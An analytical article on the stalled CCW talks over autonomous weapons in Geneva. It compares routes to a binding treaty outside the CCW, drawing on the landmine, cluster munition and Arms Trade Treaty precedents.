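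The attempt to get a negotiating mandate collapsed, but the talks will continue with a more demanding task than before. Some headlines therefore went too far, including Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian. Løvold's claim that Russia and the United States got what they had sought is also only partly right. The United States wanted the instrument labelled non-binding from the start and a timetable that ran to 2031, but got neither. Russia came closer to its aims, though it had asked for a forum for discussion and will now take part in drafting.

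Thöni and Nakamitsu have a point that the parties moved from writing elements to writing an instrument. The campaigners' criticism is stronger on the final outcome, because nothing in the mandate makes a binding result more likely in 2028 than it was in 2026. A binding result depends on whether Russia and the United States change their positions, and neither has become more willing to accept binding rules.

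### Making a treaty elsewhere

States that want binding rules sooner can write them outside the CCW. Løvold thinks they now have to, and Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to do so. There are two established ways to do this.

| Route | What it takes to start | What it takes to adopt a text | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | Consensus, or possibly a majority under Article 8 | Consensus | Blinding lasers, 1995 |
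| General Assembly | A majority vote | Usually a two-thirds vote, if the Assembly sets such a rule | Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 |
| Independent conference | A group of willing states and a host | Whatever the participants agree, often two-thirds | Landmines, 1997; cluster munitions, 2008 |

The landmine and cluster munition treaties both grew out of disappointment with the CCW. In May 1996 its parties tightened their protocol on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. That October, Canada invited other governments to return to Ottawa and sign a ban by the end of 1997, and 122 states did so. In 2006 a CCW review conference failed to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Norway began separate talks, known as the Oslo process, in February 2007, and more than 100 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

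The General Assembly can also adopt a text that failed to reach consensus elsewhere. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented a UN conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. If the GGE produced a good draft in 2028 and one or two states blocked it, the draft's supporters could also take it to the Assembly.

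Besides being faster, negotiations outside the CCW wouldn't need Russian or American consent. Negotiators could restore the provisions dropped in September and add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The result would probably be stronger and clearer than anything the CCW could adopt.

It would also lack the states whose drones matter most. Russia, the United States and Israel would almost certainly stay out, and China and India would be unlikely to join. Ukraine could hardly accept limits that Russia rejected. The cluster munitions treaty has a similar gap. Neither Russia nor Ukraine belongs to it, both have used the weapons in their war since 2022, and the United States has supplied them to Ukraine.

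A treaty can affect the main producers even if they don't join. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped production in 2016, partly because the weapons had become politically unpopular and orders had fallen. Members of a drone treaty could refuse to buy or finance autonomous weapons that broke its rules, and European governments are important customers. This pressure would probably be weaker than it was for cluster bombs, which are easy to recognise, because a buyer may not be able to tell what a drone's software allows.

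Membership could also be smaller than the vote counts suggest. The 163 states that voted in October asked the CCW to negotiate, and many want the talks to stay there. South Africa, which supports a negotiating mandate, warned in September that moving the subject elsewhere could deepen divisions. India opposes parallel sets of rules. Brazil called the CCW the best path but said the goal couldn't be "indefinitely postponed", which gives it more room to accept talks elsewhere.

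States can pursue both routes at once. After the cluster munitions treaty was complete, CCW members kept negotiating a weaker protocol that the United States, Russia and China might have accepted. In 2011 about 50 states rejected it, mostly because they feared it would legitimise weapons they had just banned. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could create the same conflict, because its members might prefer no CCW protocol to one that allowed what their treaty prohibited.

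Governments that favour a treaty therefore have to decide whether to wait for the GGE's report. Waiting means two years in which armies will buy and use more of these weapons, but it preserves the chance of rules that the main producers accept. If Russia again refuses to discuss prohibitions when the group meets in March 2027, that chance will look much smaller.
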